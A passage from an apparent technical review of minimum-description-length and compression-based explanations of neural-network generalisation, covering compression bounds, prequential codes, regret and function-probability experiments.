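Lotfi and colleagues also replaced stochastic gradient descent with gradient descent on the whole training set at once. The ResNet-18 bound moved only from 74.7% to 75.3%, and the MNIST bound from 11.6% to 11.2%. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent does not seem to be necessary for finding compressible solutions, although many researchers think it leads networks to solutions that generalise.

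### Bounds that start from a trained network

Some much tighter bounds in the same paper show how little tightness can mean. Lotfi and colleagues set aside part of the training data, trained an ordinary network on the rest, and measured description length as the distance from that network. The CIFAR-10 bound fell to 16.6%, the MNIST bound to 1.4% and the ImageNet bound to 40.9%. (The 16.6% that *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites for CIFAR-10 is this figure.)

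The best subspace dimension in these cases was zero. All the learning happened in the first stage, which adds nothing to the description length, and the remaining data served only to check the result. For CIFAR-10, the first stage used 80% of the training images, leaving 10,000 for the check. The bound is then little more than the held-out error plus a Hoeffding margin. It is valid and useful as a certificate, but as Lotfi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the network is simple.

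Transfer learning, which starts from a network pretrained on another dataset, is an intermediate case. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1% and the CIFAR-100 bound from 94.6% to 81.3%. The code describes only what the network learned on the new task and leaves out the pretrained network, which the receiver must already have.

### Whether a tight bound is an explanation

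Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, object that the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are tight for the wrong reasons. The 2026 version of their position paper examines the compression bound's two terms separately. They varied the number of training examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-10 they tried subspace dimensions of 3,500 and 10,000. For each run they measured the rounded network's training error, test error and KL divergence from the prior, which here is essentially the network's code length.

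Zhang and Louis found that the fit term is large because the rounded network makes many mistakes on its own training data. Its training error rises towards its test error as the number of examples grows. They conclude that the bound mostly reflects how much compression damages the network, whereas the networks whose generalisation needs explaining have a training error near zero.

The published code size of 1.2 KB comes to about 0.2 bits per CIFAR-10 training image. If the compressed network had fitted every training label, the relative-entropy form of the Occam bound would limit its error to about 13%. For the same formula to give the published bound of 58.2%, the compressed network must get about 32% of its training images wrong.

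Zhang and Louis also found that the complexity term, the KL divergence, stayed almost flat as they added training data, on both datasets and at both dimensions. They conclude that the term fails to capture how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data. This objection seems weaker, because the formula for the code length allows little variation once the subspace dimension and the number of shared values are fixed. The flat curve is therefore largely a product of the set-up. Lotfi and colleagues choose the dimension afresh for each dataset, and a fairer test would also choose it afresh for each sample size.

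If the labels follow a fixed rule and the network has learned it, more data should leave the description length unchanged and tighten the bound, so a constant description length is not a fault in itself. But the training error rises here, which suggests that 3,500 coordinates are too few to capture what there is to learn.

A tight bound does not by itself explain why a network generalises, and the tightest bounds in Lotfi and colleagues' paper explain the least. The contrast between true and shuffled labels is better evidence for the compression account, and it would be just as informative if every bound were ten percentage points looser. But that contrast concerns compressed networks, and the paper leaves open whether a guarantee for the compressed network can extend to the full one, which fits its training data far better and is the one people use.

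### Estimating Kolmogorov complexity directly

Another approach estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights without requiring that Bob be able to rebuild the network. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) does this with a table of small binary patterns. Earlier researchers made such tables by running enormous numbers of very small programs and counting how often each pattern came out. A pattern with frequency f has an estimated complexity of −log₂ f bits, so patterns that many programs produce count as simple.

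Bakhtiarifard and colleagues round each weight to an 8-bit integer and split the binary digits into eight layers, one for the leading digit of every weight, one for the next digit, and so on. They cut each layer into 4-by-4 blocks and look the blocks up in the table. A block that occurs n times adds its table value to the total once, plus log₂ n bits for the repetitions. They divide the total by the total for the same number of random weights, so 100% means no detectable structure.

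Their main test used Fashion-MNIST and four fully connected networks with about 0.6, 1.5, 4.2 and 13.7 million weights. They trained each network on increasing amounts of data, up to 40,000 images, for 100 epochs with three random seeds. As the amount of data grew, test accuracy rose and the estimated complexity fell. The largest network ended at about 5% of its starting complexity. Neither an older estimator that keeps only one bit per weight nor the gzip-compressed file size followed test accuracy in this way.

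This evidence is suggestive but limited. More data at a fixed number of passes also means more training steps, so the fall in complexity may partly reflect longer training. The experiment has no random-label control, and it uses only one dataset, so it cannot show whether the estimate would rank tasks by difficulty.

The estimate also depends on whether the few most extreme weights are clipped before rounding. Without clipping, they stretch the 8-bit scale so far that most other weights share the same leading digits. On 100 pretrained image models, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found a median complexity for the leading digit of 89% when they clipped at the 99.9th percentile, 78% at the 99.99th, and 35% without clipping. They report that the Fashion-MNIST trends persist after clipping. They label the values in their table for this check, which range from 90% to 97%, as reductions, but use the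 symbol that elsewhere stands for the share of complexity that remains. If the values are the share that remains, clipping would remove nearly all of the effect.

More fundamentally, the estimate differs from Kolmogorov complexity because it rates a freshly initialised network as maximally complex. The true Kolmogorov complexity of the initial weights is small, since a short program can generate them from a seed. Lotfi and colleagues use this fact when they let Bob regenerate the initial weights without adding to the description length. A lookup table of 4-by-4 blocks can detect local regularity but not such a program, and training may well increase local regularity without making the shortest description any shorter.

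### Description length as a training objective

In all the work since Hinton and van Camp described so far, researchers measured the description length of a network that they had trained to minimise its errors. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, put the length into the objective itself. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages:

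- aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by equally many b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the same with an equal run of c's added
- Dyck-1, correctly matched brackets of one kind
- Dyck-2, correctly matched brackets of two kinds
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a toy fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

The first three require counting, and Dyck-2 and the sums require the network to remember nested structure.

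Their code records the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight stored as a fraction. The weight 0.1 has a short description because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a longer one because it equals 1117/50,000. The usual L1 and L2 penalties, which add up the absolute values and the squares of the weights, are instead larger for 0.1. Both therefore allow a network to store memorised data in the later digits of small weights.

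For each language, Abudy and colleagues began with a "golden" network, which already predicts the exact probabilities, and tested whether optimisation would keep it or replace it with something worse. Code length has no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The table gives the code lengths of the golden network and the one selected under the MDL objective, then how far each selected network's test loss was above the best possible value, as a percentage.

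| Language | Golden network | MDL network | Excess loss, MDL | Excess loss, L1 | Excess loss, L2 | Excess loss, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 bits | 113 bits | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 bits | 327 bits | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
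| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The small negative value is possible because the test set contains only strings up to a certain length.)

MDL performed best on all six languages. The networks trained with the other objectives overfitted, with lower training loss and higher test loss than the golden network. But on Dyck-2, MDL shortened the network by 252 bits while raising the training loss by about 9 bits, and the shorter network predicted new strings slightly worse than the golden one. On toy English, the network it selected gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur. With limited data, the rule with the shortest total description may be only approximately correct.

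When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture and let only the weights change, MDL's advantage shrank on the three counting languages, where excess loss was at most 0.1% with MDL and at most 1.3% with the alternatives. On toy English the advantage remained large, with excess losses of 0.8% for MDL, 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2. In a third experiment, they trained golden networks for the counting languages by gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty, but could not include MDL. The networks always drifted away from the exact solution, by 0.1% to 5.0%.

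The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to L1 and L2, because the gradient-descent runs always used a coefficient of 1 for both penalties, whereas Hinton and van Camp had to try many values before weight decay worked well. Starting from a perfect network also shows only whether an objective preserves a good solution, not whether training would find one unaided.

The golden networks are tiny, at fewer than 1,000 bits each, about a tenth the size of Lotfi and colleagues' compressed CIFAR-10 network, yet each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours. Applying the same objective to image classifiers would require either a much faster search or a smooth approximation to code length that gradient descent can use. Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights are one such approximation, but fully minimising the total length on the peptide data led to the useless network.

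## Measuring description length from the learning curve

Alice can get a trained network to Bob without encoding its weights if he can train it himself. Bob has everything he needs except the labels, so Alice sends them a few at a time. After each batch, both train the network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode and decode the next batch. The whole message is shorter when the partly trained networks predict unseen labels well. Its length is the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on those unseen labels against the number of training examples.

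### The prequential code

Alice and Bob start with the inputs, the architecture, the initial weights and the full training procedure, including the random seed. Alice sends the first label with the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits for K classes. Both then train on that one example and, because they share everything else, obtain identical networks. Alice uses her copy to encode the second label, and Bob uses his to decode it. Both retrain on the two examples, and they continue in this way to the end. The total is

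$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where p with index i−1 is the probability that the network trained on the first i−1 examples gives to the correct label. The name "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential".

Once Bob has every label, he can run the same training on the full dataset and obtain Alice's final network, so the message has conveyed the network as well as the labels. A two-part code needs an explicit code for the weights, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the two-part approach doesn't specify how to design one. The prequential code instead needs a training procedure, which researchers have usually chosen already.

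Retraining after every label would take 50,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, so researchers retrain only after each block of labels. Blier and Ollivier sent the first 10 labels with the uniform code, trained a network on them, and used it to encode the next 10. They then retrained at 20, 40, 80 examples and so on up to 40,960, for 13 training runs in total. Bob can still decode every label, but the message is somewhat longer because labels early in a block do not help to predict later ones in the same block.

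### Code lengths for MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2018 Blier and Ollivier compared this code with the older methods. The table gives code lengths for the training labels in thousands of bits, including the bits needed for the model, and the test accuracy of the network used for each code.

| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
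| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they count only the weights and leave out the bits for correcting errors. The variational code is the noisy-weight method of Hinton and van Camp in modern form. (Elsewhere in the paper its MNIST length is 22.2 rather than 24.1, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

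Variational training minimises the code length directly, yet its code was about six times as long as the prequential one on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. The networks with the shortest prequential codes were also the most accurate. The variational code favoured small networks that predicted badly, so someone using it alone might have concluded that the networks that predict best do not compress their data.

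Blier and Ollivier could not say why the variational code compresses so badly. The optimisation may be imperfect, or independent noise on each weight may be a poor description of the weights that fit the data. Two-part codes have improved since then. In the 2022 compression study by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, the best one for CIFAR-10 takes 8.6 KB, or about 70,000 bits. That is shorter than the variational code but longer than the prequential one.

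The prequential code has a weakness that statisticians call the catch-up phenomenon. A large network trained on a few dozen images makes confident mistakes, which add many bits to the code. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted new labels better than guessing after about 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 before its total code length fell below that of the uniform code. Switching between networks reduces the problem. For each block, Alice uses whichever of several networks does best and sends Bob a few bits to identify it. This shortened the CIFAR-10 code by almost a quarter, so a good part of the original length reflected poor predictions early in training rather than the difficulty of the task.

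Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, shortened the codes further, mostly by updating one network continuously while replaying old examples to it. Their best results for four datasets, converted to bits, are these:

| Dataset | Code length in bits | Bits per label | Uniform code, bits per label | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 0.05 | 3.32 | 0.5% |
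| CIFAR-10 | 31,900 | 0.64 | 3.32 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet | 2,780,000 | 2.2 | 9.97 | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 125,500 | 2.5 | 6.64 | 30.3% |

The four datasets rank in the same order by bits per label as by test error. This is not very surprising, because the code length sums the network's losses on labels it had not yet trained on.

The lengths still depend heavily on the training recipe. For one network on CIFAR-10, Bornschein and colleagues cut the code from about 46,700 bits to 33,600 by correcting over-confident predictions, softening the training labels and rescaling each layer's weights, without changing the data or the basic architecture. On CIFAR-100, with a very large amount of computation, retraining from scratch at each block gave a shorter code than continuous updating, probably because networks that have already trained on part of the data tend to generalise slightly worse than fresh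 ones.

### Prequential regret

The prequential code length covers both the labels and the model. Subtracting the bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the final network leaves the model's share, called the prequential regret.

Suppose a task has two classes and 10,000 training labels. The first 100 labels take 1.0 bit each, which is no better than guessing. The next 900 take 0.4 bits each, and the last 9,000 take 0.1 bits each. The code length is 100 + 360 + 900 = 1,360 bits. The final network, trained on all 10,000 labels, has a training loss of 0.02 bits per label, so it would encode them in 200 bits. The regret is the difference, 1,160 bits. Most of it, 720 bits, comes from the last 9,000 labels, because there are so many of them.

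Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information the trained weights contain about the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly treats the area under the learning curve and above its final level as the model's description length, and uses prequential lengths to predict which feature of the data a network will learn. But the message encodes only the labels, not the weights, so it is not obvious that the regret is a description length at all.

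In their 2026 paper on compression and generalisation, Yang and colleagues present a theorem that the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights. They define this description length as the average number of bits needed to learn which weights training produced, for someone who knows the inputs, the training procedure and the true probability of every label, but not the labels themselves. As in the bits-back argument, bits that only reflect training's random choices do not count.

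The proof requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as the imagined person would after seeing the weights. Yang and colleagues call this condition interpolation-genericity. They expect it to hold for networks that nearly interpolate, since many different label sequences should lead to the same weights and leave the person unsure which one occurred. They expect it to fail for networks that underfit or memorise strongly, and they note that nobody can check it directly.

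The condition is much harder to meet than this suggests. For any given weights, both sides are probability distributions over the same label sequences. Each sums to one, so one can be at least as large as the other for every sequence only if the two are equal. Suppose two equally likely label sequences lead to the same weights. The imagined person gives each a probability of one half. A network that fits one sequence almost perfectly gives the other a probability near zero, so the condition holds for the first and fails for the second.

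A weaker result holds without the condition. The average prequential code length is always at least as large as Yang and colleagues' description length. This is because no code can be shorter, on average, than the entropy of the labels given the images, which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the images and the true label probabilities, and the weights cannot contain more information about the labels than that entropy. For a network with almost no training loss, the regret and the code length are nearly equal.

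The same argument limits what the theorem can explain. If the images fully determine the labels, the entropy is zero, and so is the theorem's description length, however complicated the network is. On random ten-way labels, the description length can reach 3.32 bits per example. So it mainly measures how much label noise the weights encode. People can usually tell the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the differences in regret between CIFAR-10 networks probably come instead from how quickly each network learned to predict well.

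### A vacuous bound and a strong correlation

Yang and colleagues use the theorem to bound test error. They take a pool of m + n labelled examples and split it at random into m for training and n for testing. Their prior over weights depends on which inputs are in the training set, so a description must also name the split, and there are as many splits as ways to choose m examples from m + n. For training with random elements, the bound is

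$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat E_{\text{train}} \,\big\|\, \hat E_{\text{pool}}\big) \le \frac{1}{m}\left[\ln\binom{m+n}{m} + \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\delta} + \ln\frac{2\xi}{\delta}\right]$$

where R is the regret, ξ depends only on m and n, and the left side is the same relative entropy as in Langford's bound, here between the error on the training set and the error on the whole pool.

This bound is vacuous for interpolating networks. With zero training error, the pool error is at most n/(m+n), reached when the network gets every test example wrong, so the left side is at most ln((m+n)/m). The term for naming the split is always at least that large. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, the left side cannot exceed 0.18, while naming the split adds 0.54 to the right side, even with zero regret. A description that can name the training set can also describe a classifier that is right on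 exactly those examples and wrong on all the others, so a short description no longer rules out any level of test error. The version of the bound for training with a fixed seed has the same defect.

The evidence for regret as a predictor is therefore the correlation Yang and colleagues measured. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using 27 combinations of three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. They trained each combination with four random seeds on five different subsets of 15,000 training images. They calculated regret from at most 40 blocks and included only networks with training accuracy above 85%.

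The regret and the generalisation gap had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 (1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line), whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification error. Their rank correlation was 0.88 in both cases. The next-best predictor by rank correlation was an estimate of how much the network's internal activations retain about its inputs, at 0.85 for the loss gap and 0.74 for the error gap. An estimate of the information stored in the weights reached only 0.47 and 0.31.

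On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and again found a Pearson correlation above 0.9. In 57 of the networks, they varied only dropout, which randomly disables units during training. Three networks with very strong weight decay and a training accuracy below 25% had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length. The regret was negative because the final versions of these networks fitted the labels worse than the earlier versions had predicted them.

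### Regret and validation error

The prequential procedure tests a network on each block of labels before the network trains on it. In the last step of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on about seven eighths of the data predicts the remaining eighth. This is ordinary validation, the usual way to estimate test error. Regret needs no extra data, since every label ends up in the training set, but it still measures performance on examples the network has not yet trained on.

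The regret is also tied to the generalisation gap by arithmetic. Write the losses per example as averages:

$$\frac{R}{m} = \big(\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}\big) + \big(\text{average prequential loss} - \text{test loss}\big)$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap in loss, one of the two quantities the regret is supposed to predict. If the final network in the toy example has a test loss of 0.08 bits, its regret of 0.116 bits per example splits into a gap of 0.06 and a remainder of 0.056. If several networks had the same code length and test loss but different training losses, regret and gap would correlate perfectly simply because the gap is part of the regret. Weight decay and dropout, which Yang and colleagues varied, tend to change the training loss.

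A correlation of 0.92 is thus less impressive than it looks. Yang and colleagues did not compare against the natural baseline, the validation loss on the last block minus the training loss, so we can't tell whether the rest of the learning curve helps.

For Bayesian models, the relation between code length and validation is exact. A Bayesian model predicts each label by averaging over all settings of its weights, giving more influence to those that explain the earlier labels well. Its prequential code length equals minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset before seeing any of it. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that this logarithm is a sum of validation scores, one for each possible size of the held-out set, with each score averaged over all ways to choose a set of that size.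 Ordinary networks do not follow this averaging rule exactly, but if the data are randomly ordered, their average loss on the next label is still the validation loss of a network trained on the labels so far.

So regret is closely related to validation error, but it combines the errors at every training-set size, from a handful of examples to nearly all of them, and the errors at small sizes sometimes add information. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three MNIST digits in red, green and blue, with the red digit as the label, and trained networks that received one, two or all three colours. With 100,000 examples, the networks had nearly the same validation loss. The prequential code was about 430 bits shorter for the network that received only red, because the others needed roughly the first 2,000 examples to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits.

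The early part of the curve can also mislead. About 10% of the terms come from models trained on less than a tenth of the data, and these can change which model scores best. Fong and Holmes fitted polynomials to 100 noisy points along a straight line. When the prior on the coefficients was very spread out, the marginal likelihood was higher for a constant than for the line, because a vague prior predicts the first few points badly. Leaving the first 10 points out of the score was enough to reverse this.

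Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, found the same bias against flexible models. They generated data from a sum of waves with nine frequencies and compared a model with all nine against one with only three. The larger model predicted new points better once it was trained on more than 50, but the smaller one had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297. They also ranked 25 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by an approximate marginal likelihood. Its correlation with test accuracy changed from positive to negative as they widened the prior on the weights, though the prior hardly affected accuracy. When they dropped the early terms of the marginal likelihood, the correlation was consistently positive.

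Dropping the early terms makes the measure more like ordinary validation, which is an improvement if the aim is only to predict test error at the full sample size. But the prequential length describes the model only through the loss incurred while learning from few examples, and dropping the early terms removes part of that loss.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss of the final model instead of its training loss:

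$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - m \cdot (\text{test loss})$$

For the toy curve with a test loss of 0.08, the excess description length is 1,360 − 800 = 560 bits. The other 600 bits of the regret are the generalisation gap, 0.06 bits for each of 10,000 examples. They represent what the network learned about its training labels that does not help it predict new ones. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any network of the given kind could reach, but that loss is usually unknown.

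Excess description length has a different purpose from regret. Donoway and colleagues use it to study whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model on a particular task) teaches the model a new ability or brings out one it already had. It counts the bits of useful structure the model learns during fine-tuning.

Regret and excess description length differ most clearly on random labels. A network that memorises random ten-way labels has a regret of at least about 3.32 bits per example, since it cannot predict any label in advance but fits them all afterwards. Its excess description length should be about zero, because nothing it could learn would help it predict new labels. Donoway and colleagues report finding this for language models when they shuffled the labels.

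The proof that excess description length is never negative on average assumes that no training step makes the model worse on new examples. A network that memorises random labels can violate this assumption by becoming confidently wrong. If its test loss rises to 9 bits and the labels took 3.32 bits each in the first pass, its excess description length is −5.7 bits per example. The result for random labels therefore depends on stopping training early or keeping the network's predictions cautious.

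Excess description length can also be near zero because the model had mastered the task before training. It measures how much the model improved during training, so it does not predict test error by itself.

Donoway and colleagues also work through a simplified case in which a single example settles which of many rules is correct. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it takes 3 bits to send, and afterwards the learner predicts every label perfectly. Donoway and colleagues limit the contribution of a yes-or-no label to one bit, but that limit holds only on average, and an unlikely label can take more. Something similar may happen when a few examples bring out an ability that a language model already has.

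A rule may also apply to only a small part of the data. If it saves 3 bits on 2% of inputs, learning it perfectly lowers the average loss by only 0.06 bits.

In a third case, a task consists of K separate concepts, and the model learns each one from the first example of it. At first, the excess description length grows with the square of the number of examples, because each new concept improves the model's later predictions on average. The excess per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, when the model has seen roughly five sixths of the concepts, and then falls as more examples repeat what it knows. Donoway and colleagues regard this rise and fall as a sign that training is teaching the model a new ability. If the model already has the ability, they expect the excess per example to fall from the start.

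The format of the answers can blur this distinction. A model may quickly learn to begin each reply with "The answer is", which produces an early burst of learning unrelated to the ability in question. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

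## Measuring the simplicity of the function instead of the weights

A code for the weights can give different lengths to two networks that behave identically. For example, some networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and turn negative signals into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and threshold by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves every output of the network the same. But it changes the sum of the squared weights, and may also change the size of the compressed file.

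The prequential code avoids this problem because it uses only predictions, but it needs a series of partly trained networks. Some researchers instead measure the simplicity of the function the trained network computes from inputs to outputs, regardless of which weights produce it. One approach estimates how often random weights would produce the same function. Another measures how sharply the outputs bend between one data point and the next.

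### Function probability

The function probability of f, written P(f), is the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. It depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from, usually the one used to initialise the network.

The smallest example is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If b, w₁ and w₂ are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit outputs 0 for every input 27.7% of the time and 1 for every input another 27.7% of the time. It computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) 1.5% of the time. Many settings give a constant output, such as any in which b, w₁ and w₂ are all negative. For AND, b + w₁ and b + w₂ must both be below zero while b + w₁ + w₂ is above zero.

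In deep networks too, simple functions tend to have far more weight settings than complex ones. The usual explanation borrows from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. If someone feeds random bits to a computer, a particular program of k bits turns up with probability 2^−k, so an object with a short program is likely to appear. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that, up to a constant factor, the probability of an object is 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Networks are not universal computers, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but a weaker bound inspired by it seems to hold:

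$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b don't depend on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple function is common.

### Seven binary inputs

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2025 paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which studies functions of seven binary inputs. Each function gives an output of 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 zeros and ones describes it. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network had ten layers of 40 units and used the tanh activation, which maps each signal to a value between −1 and 1. The experimenters drew its weights at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared.

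In their *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe how they measured complexity with a version of the Lempel–Ziv method, which many file compressors rely on. An algorithm reads the 128-bit list, adds each new pattern to a dictionary and counts the patterns. The complexity is 7 (log₂ 128) times that count, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. A list of all zeros scores 7, and the most complex lists score up to 179. True code lengths would never need to go much above 128, so these scores are not code lengths. Two other measures of complexity gave the same broad picture.

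The probability that randomly drawn weights produce a given function fell roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rose. Earlier work had found this bias towards simple functions in ReLU networks, but there it hardly changes however the weights are drawn, so researchers could not weaken it to see whether test error rose. They can weaken it in tanh networks. When the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, is larger than about 1, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which it maps even similar inputs to unrelated signals. For networks of unlimited width and depth, Mingard and colleagues prove that as σ_w grows, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, which makes every function equally likely.

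### How strong the bias has to be

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^−αK, the probability of drawing some function of complexity K is proportional to

$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With α = 1 the two effects cancel, and a random draw is as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. With α = 0.8, a draw is about a thousand times as likely to land on a given complexity level as on the level 50 bits below it.

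In the networks with σ_w = 1, the bias towards simple functions nearly cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity. The networks with σ_w = 8 were still biased towards simple functions, and the simplest were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the growth, so random draws almost always gave complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues trained σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. They used target functions of many complexities, with 1,000 random starts for each. There are 2^64 functions that fit the 64 training labels, and picking one uniformly at random gives a test error of 50% on average. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer test errors than the σ_w = 8 networks. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex,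 and both did badly on very complex ones. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one.

A further test discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target function. Raising the limit further steadily increased the error of functions chosen uniformly at random, but it hardly affected the σ_w = 1 networks because they rarely learned the newly permitted functions.

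### Predicting what training finds

These experiments don't by themselves show that function probability is the cause. A larger σ_w also changes training, because the network starts from a complex function and has to find its way to a simple one. The paper therefore includes a prediction that ignores training altogether. It reuses the factor behind the zero-error Occam bound, (1−ε)^m, which is the chance that a function with error ε fits m examples. For 64 examples that is about 4% if ε is 5%, and about one in a hundred million if ε is 25%. Multiplying this factor by the probability of drawing each complexity at random gives

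$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,(1-\epsilon(K))^m$$

where S is the training set and ε(K) is the error of the best few functions of complexity K.

The predicted distributions approximately matched those of trained networks. The average divergence between prediction and measurement was 0.27 for σ_w = 1 and 0.28 for σ_w = 8, compared with 2.26 between the two kinds of network. However, a statistical test requested by a referee (*Peer Review File*) showed that the predicted and measured averages differed in nearly every case.

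One result in the supplement is evidence that function probability doesn't fully explain generalisation. In ReLU networks, σ_w has almost no effect on function probability, and it had little effect on test error when Mingard and colleagues trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. But when they trained with squared error, networks that started with large weights generalised worse. The training method can therefore change test error while the function probabilities stay almost the same.

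The referees disagreed about the small scale, and one called a network of this shape on seven binary inputs "extremely unrealistic". The authors replied that this network can compute all 2^128 functions, so it can overfit as badly as any network, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. Another referee asked what the paper added to existing theory of infinitely wide networks. According to the revised paper, that theory shows how closely a network's inductive bias must match the task, but not why it so often does.

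The seven-input setting seems a reasonable place to look for a mechanism, since nobody could count functions this way for photographs. There is much less evidence on real images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images generalised worse as σ_w or depth increased, as the theory predicts. The experimenters estimated the complexity of these functions by the share of images that have a differently labelled point close by. This estimate is rough, and they couldn't calculate the probabilities needed to repeat the prediction.

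### When the bias does not help

A bias towards simple functions helps only when the target is simple. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learning method has an error of 50% on inputs it has not seen. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others, though it need not be much worse because complex targets are so numerous.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on the parity function, which outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd, so flipping any bit changes the answer. With five-bit inputs, networks with σ_w = 1 trained on 16 of the 32 possible inputs did worse than guessing on the rest. With seven-bit inputs and 100 training examples, they learned parity well.

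A target function that compresses well may still not be simple for a neural network. For example, the five-input function whose list of outputs is 1001 repeated eight times has low Lempel–Ziv complexity. It outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, a rule that a single unit cannot compute. The function never appeared in 100 million random draws of the ten-layer network, and trained networks generalised poorly on it, so function probability was a better guide than compressed length in this case.

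### The probability of fitting the labels

Many functions can fit the same training set. The marginal likelihood P(S) is the sum of their function probabilities, which is the chance that a network with random weights gets every training label right. Suppose the single unit's training set gives the output 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Only "always 0" and AND fit, so P(S) is 27.7% + 1.5%, or about 29%. Of the random weight draws that fit, 5% compute AND.

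For tasks with two classes, the marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound turns P(S) into a limit on test error. With probability at least 1−δ over the choice of m training examples,

$$E \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}\right)$$

where E is the average true error of networks with random weights that happen to fit the training set. This is a PAC-Bayes bound in which the prior is the random draw of weights and the second distribution is the same draw restricted to networks that fit. The KL divergence between them is ln(1/P(S)), which is the net description length from the bits-back argument, in natural units instead of bits.

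Suppose a random network fits all 10,000 training labels with probability 2^−1000. With δ = 0.05, the upper limit on error is 6.8%. By the counting argument for codes, a random labelling almost always has a probability of about 2^−10,000 or less, which raises the limit to at least about 50%.

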